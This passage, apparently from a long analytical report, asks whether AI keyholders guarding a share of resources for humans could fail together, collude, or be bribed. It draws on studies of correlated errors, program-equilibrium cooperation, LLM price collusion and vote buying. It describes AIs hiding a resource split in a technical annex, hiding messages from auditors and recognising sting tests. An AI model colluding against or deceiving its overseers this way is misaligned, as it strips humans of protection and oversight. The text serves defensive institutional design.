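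Some of the correlation arises because certain questions are hard for every model. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for which questions were hard for the leading models, the correlation fell to 0.28. That difference matters more to someone trying to build more varied models than to the beneficiary, who loses the same 8 points of the flow whether the keyholders shared a blind spot or faced a hard question.

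Hossain and colleagues also found that leading models shared few errors with a group of smaller, openly available models (a correlation of 0.07). The smaller models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so they would make poor sole keyholders. But if every keyholder must consent, a weak keyholder that makes different errors cannot cause a wrongful revocation alone and might stop one, though its mistakes would more often block good repairs.

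### From test questions to a promise

These studies are good evidence against assuming that AIs from different developers are independent, but we can infer little from them about how often such AIs would wrongly consent to a revocation.

Kim and colleagues' measure uses only questions that both models got wrong, so it measures how similar the wrong answers were, but not how often both models would be wrong. The multiple-choice format can also create patterns. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that the largest pattern across 24 models, beyond general skill, came from a preference for certain answer letters, and that this pattern depended on a single small model. There is no reason to think that such a preference affects promises.

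A more important difference between a keyholder and a test-taker is that a keyholder can refuse when it is unsure, whereas a test requires an answer to every question. Its developer can also train it to refuse unless the case for a cut is overwhelming. This could make wrongful consent much rarer than the error rates above suggest, even if the keyholders' remaining errors were highly correlated.

However, the administration chooses what to propose, when, and with which arguments, whereas researchers do not choose their questions to make every model fail. If the administration has copies of the AI keyholders, or models much like them, it could privately test a thousand versions of its proposal and submit the one that convinces them all. Even a rare shared weakness would then be enough to win every AI keyholder's consent. It is an open question whether this danger outweighs the benefit of a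 habit of refusing, and benchmark scores cannot settle it.

### Copies with different instructions

A developer might offer three copies of one model as three keyholders. One copy has instructions to consider the law, one to consider the economy, and one to look for harm to humans. The copies could write very different opinions about the same proposal.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured how much extra copies of a model add on problems that require a rough numerical estimate. They collected about 2.5 million answers from 15 models. Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so thirty copies counted as 1.1 independent estimators. Errors in answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591, so thirty different models would count as 1.65. Giving each copy separate instructions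 brought a small gain, but it was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

The copies also debated their answers for three rounds, which removed 93 percent of the disagreement within a team but did not change the shared error. Unanimity among copies after a discussion is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

Hossain and colleagues found results more favourable to copies. They ran five models under two styles of prompt each. On one dataset, errors were less correlated between two versions of the same model (0.136) than between two different models (0.214), but a second dataset showed the reverse. The lowest correlations came from models that behaved in opposite ways under the two prompts, which may reflect opposite biases more than better judgement. Changing only the random seed used in training did not help, as pairs of such models had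 correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

Different instructions can thus change which mistakes a model makes, but not reliably. They also don't give the copies the other kinds of independence, because their shared developer can retrain them all in one step and whoever writes their instructions can change those instructions. Three copies should therefore count as one keyholder. A copy told to look for reasons to refuse could still be useful as an adviser within that keyholder.

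### Different models with one briefing

Suppose instead that the keyholders really are different: three unrelated AIs, a court and an assembly. The administration falsely tells them all that its largest power plants are failing, and that humans will lose everything unless their share falls to 12 percent for a few years. Each keyholder thinks carefully and consents.

None of the five keyholders could see the plants, so better reasoning would not have protected them. Whoever writes the report they all rely on in effect controls all five keys. If that report is false with probability 0.05 and convincing whenever it is false, all five wrongly consent with probability at least 0.05.

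Small experiments by Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, show how using different models can and cannot help here. Four AI reviewers from three model families looked for planted errors in five pieces of code, without seeing the rules the code was supposed to follow. One piece broke a rule about which medical codes can serve as a patient's main diagnosis, and all four reviewers missed it in all five attempts. Another swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught this every time, while the other three reviewers never did, and Claude's reviews described the swapped figures as correct.

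So a varied panel helps if one member happens to know the missing fact. If none does, the panel needs an outside reference. Automated checks containing the actual rules caught all five errors, although this was an easy test because the checks targeted exactly those errors.

Rewriting the briefing for each keyholder would not fix the problem. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier experiment that gave programmers specifications in three languages, all written by the same author, and they call its independence "syntactic only." Shared material can also link otherwise unrelated errors. Ali found no link between a model's errors on different questions when it answered each one independently, but found one when the questions shared worked examples.

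An independent second source helps. If the court orders its own measurement of the flow, and that measurement is also wrong with probability 0.05 but for unrelated reasons, the probability that both are wrong is 0.0025. If the court's inspectors only copy the readings from the administration's meters, that probability is 0.05 again.

### Certifying independence

Each kind of independence needs its own evidence, and each can lapse while the list of keyholders stays the same.

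| Kind | Evidence for it | How it could lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Different controllers | Records of who can direct, retrain, replace or switch off each keyholder | One developer buys another |
| Different training and errors | Each model's ancestry and training data, and tests for shared errors | Two developers retrain their models on a third model's output |
| Different information | A trail from each important figure back to whoever measured it | A keyholder closes its own inspectorate to save money |
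| Different exposure to pressure | A list of each keyholder's funders, regulators and suppliers | A new law gives one authority power over all their licences |

The pair of models from Google and Writer shows that documents alone are not enough for the second row. Tests can reveal links that nobody disclosed. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) offers one method, which compares how often two models give the same wrong answer with the rate expected from the other models' answers.

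Showing that keyholders are dependent is much easier than showing that they are independent. To be 95 percent confident that the keyholders would all wrongly consent in fewer than one case in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 cases without a joint failure. Real proposals to revoke a promise might come once a decade, so nearly all the cases would have to be invented, and an AI might behave differently if it recognised a test. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, reaches a similar conclusion about safety-critical software. It argues that when the required reliability is extremely high, neither experiments nor other arguments can justify assuming that separate versions of a program fail independently.

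A single correlation score can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues simulated a weakness that affected only some of their ten judges. As they increased the share of affected cases to 20 percent, the panel's majority decisions got worse, but it looked more independent: the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the effective number of judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0. A certifier should therefore also look for groups of keyholders that fail together on particular kinds of proposal.

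A certificate applies only to the versions the certifier tested. In Zietsman's experiment, a coding assistant that Amazon had adapted from a Claude model missed errors that a newer Claude model caught every time. Retraining can make keyholders' errors more alike or less alike, and nobody can tell which without retesting the keyholders.

The certificate should therefore expire whenever someone retrains, sells or merges a keyholder. Until the keyholders pass again, the charter could suspend their power to approve a cut, and humans would keep receiving their 20 percent. The suspension would need an exception for repairs that benefit humans, because otherwise a keyholder could obstruct them by updating its own software every few months.

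## Whether the keyholders can collude

Keyholders can collude even if they never make the same mistake. They collude when they coordinate for their own gain against the beneficiary they should be protecting. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) distinguishes explicit collusion, in which the parties meet, exchange messages or sign agreements, from tacit collusion, in which they cooperate by watching and matching each other's moves.

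Three AIs might sign a cut to the human share for different reasons. If a false report has convinced them that the power plants are failing, they have made a correlated error, and better information would stop them. If they approve a switch from electricity to computing power because humans need computing power more, they honestly agree. If they approve a cut they know would hurt humans because each will get part of the savings, they are colluding, and better information would not stop them. An observer sees the same three signatures in each case. Idowu and colleagues regard this as the fundamental difficulty in monitoring AIs, since similar training can make them act alike without coordinating.

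### A bargain over 20 units

Suppose the rule is 3-of-5, so the three AIs can revoke the promise without the court or the assembly. Revoking it entirely frees 20 units of electricity a year. One AI wants to build telescopes, another wants to prove theorems, and the third wants to restore forests. They share no aim, but all of them can use the electricity. If they split it equally, each gains about 6.7 units a year.

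AIs with different aims can still strike this bargain, but concern for humans might prevent it. Suppose an AI values each unit that humans receive at a fraction w of a unit of its own. It then loses the equivalent of 20w units from revocation, so it wants at least that much of the freed flow. The AIs can find a division that satisfies them all if their fractions add up to less than 1. Three AIs with fractions of 0.2 can do it, because they need 4 units each, or 12 of the 20 available. If ten such AIs all had to consent, they would need 40 units, and no deal would be possible.

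Extra keyholders therefore make collusion harder if each cares about humans at least a little. Keyholders that don't care about humans at all don't make it harder, because even a tiny share of the flow will satisfy them. A single keyholder with a fraction of 1 or more can block every such deal if its consent is required.

The AIs also have to trust each other to divide the gain, because whichever of them operates the power lines could wait for the others to sign and then keep all 20 units. To prevent this, their proposal can replace the humans' 20 percent in the charter with a third of that share for each AI, and require all three to consent to any later change. The kind of rule that protected the humans would then protect the AIs from each other. Like the humans' protection, this would work only if the charter bound whoever ran the lines.

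### Why Yudkowsky expects AIs to cooperate against humans

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that sufficiently capable AIs would strike such bargains and leave humans out. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he imagines 20 superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any human) with different aims, and argues that the natural outcome is for them to cooperate with each other but not with humanity.

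The argument starts from the premise that, as with the 20 units, the AIs can all do better by cooperating than by working against each other, whatever each wants the resources for.

It then assumes that they can predict or verify one another. An AI that understood another's code, or could estimate its likely behavior, would know whether the other would keep its side of a bargain. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that secretly wants to make paperclips checks designs from an AI that secretly wants to make staples. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify that commitment, it has a reason to approve them. In a simpler version, the designer hides in its design the code for a new AI that will divide the universe between the two. The checker can read this code, but its human overseers cannot. A proposal to amend the 20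 percent promise could similarly include a technical annex that divides the freed flow in a way only the AIs would notice.

The remaining premise is that humans cannot join on the same terms, because they cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the website for Yudkowsky's co-written book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares humans to people buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. A buyer who cannot tell them apart should buy only if more than 80% of the cars work. But a clever dealer who notices the buyer's ignorance will offer the broken ones, while still dealing honestly with mechanics.

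If that comparison is right, humans can learn little from an AI's good record with other AIs. The administration might keep its promises to partners that can check them and break its promise to humans, without losing the other AIs' trust.

The conclusion follows if all three premises hold, but each could fail for a particular set of keyholders. A keyholder that loses from every possible cut has no joint gain to share. Humans may also have some leverage over the AIs that does not depend on reading their code. The premise about verification has received the most formal study.

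### Programs that cooperate on proof

The usual setting is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two prisoners each serve two years if both stay silent and three years if both inform. If only one informs, the informer serves one year and the other serves four. Each prisoner serves a year less by informing, whatever the other does, so the standard prediction is that both inform, although both would prefer mutual silence. The general version calls staying silent "cooperating" and informing "defecting".

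Computer programs can escape the dilemma if they can read each other's source code. One solution is a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this is fragile, because if someone adds a meaningless comment to one copy, the original defects against it. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but if the opponent does the same, neither simulation ever finishes.

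*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) examines a program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic that applies to formal systems strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", it can also prove P.

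Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If the system can prove P, it can prove that each FairBot cooperates. Each FairBot then finds the proof about the other and cooperates, so P is true. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves that if P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves P. Each FairBot then finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

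FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that its formal system proves only true statements. Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. A FairBot that searches only proofs up to a certain length also works if the limit is high enough. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that researchers have checked this kind of cooperation by machine.

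FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, even though it could safely exploit them. Barasz and colleagues consider this a weakness and designed PrudentBot to correct it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore cooperates with FairBot but exploits programs that always cooperate. Humans who had lost their economic leverage would be in the same position as those programs, because they could not withhold anything from an AI that broke its word.

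FairBot shows that two parties can cooperate without goodwill or a shared aim if they can verify each other. AI keyholders may not be able to do this, because a language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that its developer sets through training, and nobody can currently derive from them a proof that the model will sign or refuse. Leskelä, in *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, doubts that even much greater intelligence would make this possible. Researchers know the full wiring of a worm with 302 neurons and still mostly cannot explain its behaviour. AIs with separate training might even be worse than humans at judging each other's honesty, because humans share an evolutionary history that adapted them to social life.

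Leskelä also describes ways around the problem. AIs might redesign themselves to be easier to read once this brought them better bargains, so later systems would be good at making credible commitments even though early ones were poor at it. Trust could also pass through intermediaries. If one AI can read a second because they share components, and the second trusts a third because of their history, the first and third can deal through the second. Certifying that two keyholders cannot read each other would then not guarantee that they cannot collude.

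Colluders may not need proof. *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* describes code inspection as plausible but unnecessary for an alliance between AIs whose aims conflict with humanity's. Trying to revoke a promise is also less risky for them than cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If all three AIs must sign and one refuses, the share stays at 20 percent, and the two that signed are no worse off unless somebody punishes the attempt.

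### Rivals and zero-sum contests

Some people expect AIs with different aims to be each other's enemies. If one wants to fill the world with paperclips and another with pencils, they cannot both succeed, so their contest looks zero-sum, meaning whatever one gains, the other loses.

Suppose two rival AIs can either leave 20 units with humans or take them and toss a coin for the lot. In a zero-sum contest, each AI would be indifferent, because an even chance of winning the 20 units would exactly offset an even chance of its rival winning them. An AI that prefers the coin toss is therefore not in a zero-sum contest. It wants to beat its rival, but it also wants the two of them to take the units from humans first.

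Partial rivalry can still prevent a deal. Suppose an AI loses r units of value for every unit that another AI gains. If two AIs split the 20 units equally, each gains 10 − 10r, which is positive whenever r is less than 1. If three AIs split them equally, each gets about 6.7 units while its rivals together get 13.3, so the deal is worthwhile only if r is less than one half. With more rivals, a weaker rivalry is enough to stop an equal split.

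The keyholders could revoke the promise through even a temporary alliance, because it has to last only until the revocation takes effect. This holds even if, as defenders of the zero-sum view argue, one AI will eventually control everything and so no alliance between AIs can be permanent. They add that an AI might just as well ally with humans against another AI, but humans who cannot inflict losses on anyone have little to offer as allies. Fear between keyholders is more useful to humans, since a keyholder may refuse to sign for as long as it fears what its rivals would do with their shares.

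A developer might try to train the keyholders to oppose each other. Yudkowsky accepts that two AIs with exactly opposite aims might work against each other, but doubts that anyone can instil aims so precisely with current training methods. His critics answer that it is easy to reverse a training objective, but doing so would not guarantee that the trained AI had the opposite aim. The humans in the example also need only one keyholder that reliably loses from any cut, rather than two AIs that oppose each other in everything.

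### Drexler's case for designing collusion out

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks designers can readily prevent collusion, even among superintelligent AIs. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he proposes dividing large tasks much as human organisations do. Some AIs compete to propose plans and others compete to find faults in them. Humans choose a plan with AI advice, and specialised AIs carry it out while others monitor them. People would not have to trust any individual AI, because other AIs would have the job of exposing its deceptions.

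Drexler lists conditions that make collusion harder. The table applies them to the AI keyholders of the 20 percent promise.

| Condition | Do the keyholders meet it? |
|---|---|
| Many actors would have to collude | Not with three AIs, though the charter could add more |
| One defector can defeat the plan | Yes if everyone must consent, but under 3-of-5 another keyholder might replace the one that refuses |
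| The actors have different histories and opposed objectives | Only if somebody selects them for this |
| Information flows through a few limited channels | Possibly, but each keyholder needs evidence about the proposal |
| Each actor makes a single decision that others can barely observe | Hardly, because the promise lasts for decades and the public wants to see who signed |
| The actors do not share knowledge of their situation | Hardly, because the charter and the list of keyholders are public |

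Together, these conditions could make collusion very difficult. Suppose ten AIs must all approve a cut. Each judges one proposal with no memory of earlier ones, and can send out only a vote and its reasons. Its developer has trained it to look for harm to humans, and it would receive nothing from the savings. An AI that wanted to collude could not contact the others, recall a past favour or return one later. If each independently had an even chance of joining a plot, all ten would join about once in a thousand attempts. But AIs that reason alike might not decide independently, so Drexler also wants their training and roles to differ.

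Drexler also disputes where the burden of proof lies. He claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so a critic would have to show that collusion defeats every arrangement. He thinks rejecting the whole approach would take something like a theorem. Yudkowsky does not expect a formal proof either way. He replies that it is somewhat hubristic to expect 20 entities much smarter than their designer to accept a bad outcome they could all avoid. The designer can block only the strategies he thinks of, and the entities may find another.

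Who should bear the burden of proof depends on what the humans would otherwise do. A developer who would otherwise rely on a single AI loses little by adding critics that might collude, so Drexler is right that a vague fear of collusion is a poor reason to leave them out. But humans who give up their bargaining power because three AIs hold keys could lose everything if the keys fail. They need evidence about those three AIs, because knowing that some other arrangement would have worked doesn't help them.

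Drexler's design also suits advisers better than keyholders, because he has in mind AIs that answer questions and don't need to follow events over time. A keyholder without a memory would not notice that the administration had submitted the same cut five times under different names. Humans could keep a record and show it to a fresh copy of the AI with each proposal. But they would have to guard it, since anyone who could alter it could influence the keyholders or pass messages between them.

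### What economists say about dividing power

Economists have studied similar arrangements among self-interested officials. In *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*, Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997) observe that a constitution cannot specify what officials should do in every situation, which leaves room for abuse. Elections are the main way to discipline officials but are not sufficient. Separating the executive from the legislature helps when their interests conflict and neither can set policy without the other's agreement.

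An earlier version of the paper, *Separation of powers and accountability*, warns that a badly designed separation can leave voters worse off by creating a common pool problem, in which several parties can draw on the same resource and each bears only part of the loss. Suppose each of the three AI keyholders could separately approve a deduction of 5 units from the human share. An AI would gain nothing by holding back, because the others could take the units instead, so humans might lose 15. If the AIs had to approve each other's deductions, each could block the others' deductions.

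They could also agree to approve them all. Joint consent protects the public only while the bodies' interests conflict, and a side deal that benefits each of them removes the conflict. A unanimity rule would meet Persson and colleagues' requirement of joint consent, but it would not make the AI keyholders' interests conflict. The main protection in their model is that voters can dismiss officials, and humans who cannot replace the AI keyholders lack that protection.

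Laffont and Martimort's *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999) studies collusion between a regulator and the firm it oversees. A regulator who discovers something the firm wants to hide can offer to keep quiet for a price. Laffont and Martimort show that splitting the regulator's tasks and information sources among several regulators can reduce each one's discretion. The regulators then compete, which makes it easier to design rules that deter such deals.

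For the 20 percent promise, this supports having one keyholder measure what the plants generate and another measure what humans receive. If the administration under-delivered, neither inspector could sell it complete secrecy. The result depends on what Laffont and Martimort call safe offers, which are side deals the firm would accept whatever its private circumstances. It also covers only deals between a firm and each regulator, not a pact among the regulators. If two AI inspectors could pool their information and bargain as one, dividing the measurements between them would probably lose most of its benefit.

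Dividing authority can reduce efficiency even when nobody colludes. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, attributes the existence of multiple regulators to the government's limited ability to commit, which is also the problem with a revocable promise. In his model, a firm profits less from its private information under two regulators than under one, but the outcome is also less efficient.

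### Language models that set prices

The best experimental evidence on collusion between AIs comes from simulated markets. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two language models run competing firms and told each to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The models could see both firms' past prices but could not communicate, and their instructions did not suggest colluding or avoiding a price war. They quickly settled on prices well above the competitive level.

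Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices and profits. When the instructions repeated that long-run profit was the goal, profits came close to what a monopolist would have made. When they mentioned instead that a lower price could increase sales, prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. The models' written reasoning suggested concern about price wars. To test whether this concern affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an earlier point and replaced a model's reasoning with a passage from another run that advised against price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices. In an August 2026 version of the paper, they report that their main results also hold for GPT-5.2 and for markets where the firms use different kinds of pricing agent.

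*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested whether mixing models from different developers prevents collusion. Lee used cheap models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with reasoning set to the minimum each allowed. He ran each combination of models 20 times, with four firms competing for 200 rounds in each run. The firms had a strong incentive to undercut each other. If all four charged the monopoly price of about 2.05, each earned 0.20 a round, but a firm that dropped its price to 1.50 could earn 0.34, while its rivals' earnings fell to 0.08.

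When all four firms used Claude, they captured 79 percent of the extra profit available from acting as a monopoly. Gemini firms captured 72 percent and DeepSeek firms 24 percent. GPT firms captured none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level. Overall, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than single-model markets. Only those with one firm of each kind were significantly less collusive than the single-model average. However, an earlier study by Keppo and co-authors, cited by Idowu and colleagues, found that more agents and more varied algorithms did reduce collusion, so it remains unclear whether mixing models helps.

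Lee also found that Gemini opened with the highest prices, but DeepSeek and Claude earned more in mixed markets by charging slightly less. Someone investigating a suspicious revocation could therefore be wrong to assume that the keyholder that gained most arranged it. Two GPT firms were enough to stop prices from settling in any market, so an erratic participant can unintentionally upset a tacit understanding.

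Outside the laboratory, OpenAI agents running in separate environments coordinated with one another, according to an investigation by researchers at METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

This evidence is a reason not to assume that AIs will compete, or stay separate, just because their designers intended it. But no participant in the pricing experiments or the OpenAI case had a reason to resist. Every firm in the simulated markets gained when prices rose, and the customers who lost had no say in them. The OpenAI agents shared a goal. A keyholder that would lose from a cut does have a reason to resist, and these findings don't show whether other AIs could get it to agree. The pricing agents also had hundreds of rounds to learn each other's habits, while keyholders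 might vote on a revocation once in a decade.

### Penalties, informers, rotation and audits

The easiest remedy is to instruct the keyholders not to collude. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tried this on pairs of AI firms in an experiment that Lee summarises. The instruction did not reduce collusion, but an external enforcement mechanism did.

Penalties are meant to make collusion unprofitable. Idowu and colleagues describe several for AIs, including lower scores in training, loss of access to tools or shared memory, and exclusion from the system. They cite a simulation by Chica and co-authors in which collusion between simple learning algorithms almost disappeared as the penalty for high prices increased.

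Suppose an AI values each year's income at 90 percent of the previous year's. A third of the 20 units, paid every year from next year, is worth 60 units to it today. If humans catch half of all plots in time to stop them, a penalty of more than 60 units would deter it. If they catch only one in ten, the penalty must exceed 540 units, which is 27 years of the humans' 20-unit share. Better detection is therefore more practical than harsher punishment. Humans must also detect the plot before the revocation takes effect, because they may be unable to punish anyone afterwards. A compulsory delay between the vote and the revocation would give them time to do so.

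A penalty works only if the AI cares about what it would lose and will still exist to lose it. Excluding an AI from the keyholder list matters little to it if another AI with the same aims takes its place. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer could also change a model slightly and present it as a new one with a clean record. The charter could count a modified model as the same offender, but someone would have to decide how much change makes it a new model.

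Leniency programmes reward the first member of a cartel to confess. In 2016, the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers €2.93 billion, but MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. A similar reward could make each AI keyholder worry that another would report their collusion first.

Suppose three AIs would each gain 60 units by colluding, and each thinks that each of its two partners will stay silent with probability 0.7, independently of the other. Both partners stay silent with probability 0.49, so an AI's expected gain from colluding is about 29 units, and a certain reward of 30 would persuade it to report. If ten AIs had to collude, each one's share would be only 18 units and all nine partners would stay silent with probability 0.04, so a reward of one unit would be enough. This is a good argument for having many keyholders, but it depends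 on their distrusting each other. If they could verify one another as FairBots can, each would be nearly certain of its partners' silence, and with three AIs the reward would have to approach 60 units.

Humans must also be able to pay the reward and give the AIs reason to believe they will, which they could do by placing a deposit in escrow. Idowu and colleagues warn that AIs might file false reports against rivals, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect rewards. False reports would do limited damage if an accusation only suspended a keyholder's power to approve cuts, since humans would keep their 20 percent during the investigation. To discourage staged plots, the charter could allow payment only for evidence that led to a proven case, and never to the same group twice.

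Rotation replaces keyholders before they can build a relationship. Human regulators rotate staff partly because officials who deal with an industry for years may come to see things its way. For AIs, rotation works only to the extent that collusion depends on a shared history. It should disrupt understandings like those in the pricing experiments, which developed over many rounds, but not a bargain between AIs that could verify each other as soon as they met. It also gives power to whoever chooses the replacements, and someone would have to test each new keyholder for independence from the others.

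Audits depend on colluders leaving traces. Idowu and colleagues recommend logging the messages AIs exchange and the actions they take, and examining a random sample of these records. But AIs may hide messages in ordinary text, and tacit collusion may involve no messages. The pricing agents wrote down their plans, but Lee treats these plans only as descriptions, because a model's stated reasoning need not reflect what produced its action. Auditing can also make collusion harder to detect if AIs learn to avoid the patterns that auditors penalise.

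Auditors could avoid relying on traces by inviting a keyholder to join a fake plot and seeing whether it reported them. If nine out of ten invitations were tests, a penalty of about 7 units for failing one would deter an AI that hoped to gain 60 units from a real plot. But the AI must be unable to tell the tests from genuine offers, and the auditors might need another AI to write convincing tests. If a keyholder could read a potential partner's code well enough to trust it, the keyholder could also recognise an auditor.

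## How the voting rule changes each keyholder's choice

The earlier calculations assumed that each keyholder had the same probability of wrongful consent, such as 0.1, under every rule. But a keyholder may choose differently when three consents are enough to revoke the promise than when its refusal alone would preserve it. Moving from 3-of-5 to 5-of-5 can therefore change that probability as well as the number of consents needed.

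### Buying five votes for almost nothing

Capture occurs when an outside party gets keyholders to consent by paying or threatening them. Unlike collusion, it doesn't require the keyholders to bargain with each other. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) shows that five keyholders can cost much less to bribe than one.

Suppose revoking a promise requires consent from three of five keyholders. All five want the promise to stand, and each would lose the equivalent of 10 units if it were revoked. The administration privately offers each of them 11 units for a decisive consent, meaning one given when exactly two others consent, and 0.01 units for any other consent.

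| Other keyholders who consent | Outcome for a keyholder that refuses | Outcome for a keyholder that consents |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | 0 | +0.01 |
| Two | 0 | +1 |
| Three or four | −10 | −9.99 |

Consenting is better in every row, so a keyholder should consent whatever it expects the others to do. All five consent, so no single consent is decisive. As promised, the administration pays 0.05 units in total for a revocation that causes the keyholders a combined loss of 50. A keyholder deciding alone would have demanded more than 10.

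Even if all five keyholders see the trap and promise each other to refuse, each still does better by breaking that promise, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The administration needs to make offers to only four keyholders, because each of the four then finds that three others have consented anyway. It could leave out the human assembly, and an investigator would find four consents and hardly any money.

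The scheme fails under a 5-of-5 rule because revocation passes only if everyone consents. Every consent is then decisive, so the administration owes each keyholder 11 units, or 55 in total. A 4-of-5 rule is as vulnerable to the scheme as 3-of-5. All five keyholders would again consent and none would be decisive, so requiring one fewer consent cuts the price of revocation from 55 units to almost nothing.

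### What the buyer needs

Dal Bó's result depends on several conditions. The buyer must see how everyone voted, since the payments depend on it. The keyholders must care about the outcome and the payment but not about their own votes, and they must be unable to make binding contracts with each other. They must also believe the offer. If exactly three consented, the administration would owe 33 units, and a keyholder that doubted that the administration would pay might refuse.

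Dal Bó thinks a buyer that expects to deal with many committees could build a reputation for paying. The AI administration might find it easier to put 33 units in escrow under a program that reads the keyholders' signatures and pays automatically. Multisignature control relies on the same technology.

A rival bidder could also block the scheme by paying keyholders to refuse. Dal Bó finds that costless capture disappears when several buyers compete, but can survive if entering the contest costs even a little. The natural rivals are the humans, who may have little to offer.

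The result might explain why some American interest groups have received benefits worth about 10,000 times what they spent on politics, a figure Dal Bó takes from other researchers. The figure is weak support for the result, because influence could be cheap for many other reasons.

### Raising the price

If the administration can reward a keyholder only for that keyholder's own vote, or only for the final result, it must fully compensate three keyholders, which costs 33 units. Under secret ballots, the administration can reward keyholders only for the result because it can't see individual votes.

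Even then, uncertainty can help the buyer. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) considers a committee of three that needs two votes. Each member's loss is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the member knows it. To be sure of two particular members, the buyer must pay each of them 1, or 2 in total.

Bribing all three is cheaper, because each is then less likely to be decisive. Suppose a member's loss is v, and the others consent if their losses are below v. The member is decisive with probability 2v(1 − v), so its expected loss from consenting is 2v²(1 − v). This is never more than 8/27, so a bribe just above that amount gets all three to consent, for about 0.89 in total. By the same method, if each of the five keyholders had a loss between 0 and 20, the administration could secure three consents by paying the five about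 21 units in total, compared with 60 if it paid only three. Under 5-of-5 it would have to pay 100.

Another defence is to ensure that keyholders lose something by consenting, whether or not revocation succeeds. Legislators, for example, may lose their seats for an unpopular vote even if it didn't change the outcome. If each keyholder loses 2 units by consenting, the administration has to compensate four of them for that loss, so the price under 3-of-5 rises from almost nothing to a little over 8.

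This defence needs public votes, but Dal Bó recommends secret ones unless the people watching are well informed and can impose strong penalties. By that test, publicity would do little to restrain an AI keyholder that humans cannot dismiss. The conflict is smaller under 5-of-5, where a secret ballot would hide only who refused, because a successful revocation shows that everyone consented.

The keyholders could also sign a binding pact under which anyone who consents pays the rest a large sum. Dal Bó suggests that political parties partly serve this purpose, because they can discipline members who vote against the party. But the pact would also let its members set the price of their consent, and they might use it to demand a high price instead of protecting the promise. AIs able to enforce such a pact could also enforce a bargain among themselves against the humans.

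Finally, the charter could let the keyholders switch to unanimity after hearing the administration's offers. They would vote on the switch in secret, so the administration could not pay them directly for that vote and would have to compensate enough keyholders to block the switch. If all five must approve the switch, one blocker is enough and the price is 11. If three must approve it, the price is 33, and if any one keyholder can demand it, the price is 55. Dal Bó warns that letting any one member demand unanimity gives every member a veto, which could paralyse an ordinary committee. For a promise that stays in force by default, the charter might as well require unanimity from the start.

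### What 55 units does not cover

If revocation saves the administration 20 units a year, the administration recovers a bribe of 55 units in less than three years. The size of the bribe depends on what the keyholders would lose, which may be far less than what the humans would lose.

It also assumes that each keyholder is a single decision-maker. An assembly decides by majority, so the administration can offer its members the same kind of deal and get the assembly's consent for almost nothing. If the court also has several judges who decide by majority, the administration has to fully compensate only the three AIs, and the price falls to 33. Voters might not punish assembly members who took part. Dal Bó points out that a government can direct its offers to whole districts, for example by promising public works, so that voters understand what their representative's vote was for.

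The buyer in Dal Bó's model can only offer payments, but the administration might also be able to punish keyholders who refuse, for example by cutting off their electricity. If it credibly threatens anyone who refuses with a loss of 11 units, each keyholder is better off consenting whatever the others do, under both 3-of-5 and 5-of-5. If they all consent, the administration never has to carry out the threat and pays nothing. Requiring unanimity therefore makes bribery expensive but doesn't protect against threats, which only keyholders the administration can't harm are able to resist.

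### Officials with little to lose

Limiting what officials gain from their posts can also make them cheaper to bribe. *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2011) models a president who comes from the poor majority and sets taxes and payments to the poor. Without checks on his power, he already takes as much as he wants for himself and gives the rest to the poor, so a rich lobby cannot profitably bribe him.

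With checks, a legislature can stop the president from taking anything for himself. The poor then receive more, as long as the rich are not organised. But if the rich do organise, they can pay the president to reduce what the poor receive, because he gets nothing extra from office and values a first payment highly. When this is likely enough, poor voters are better off removing the checks and letting the president take some money for himself. Acemoglu and colleagues report similar results for a version with veto players.

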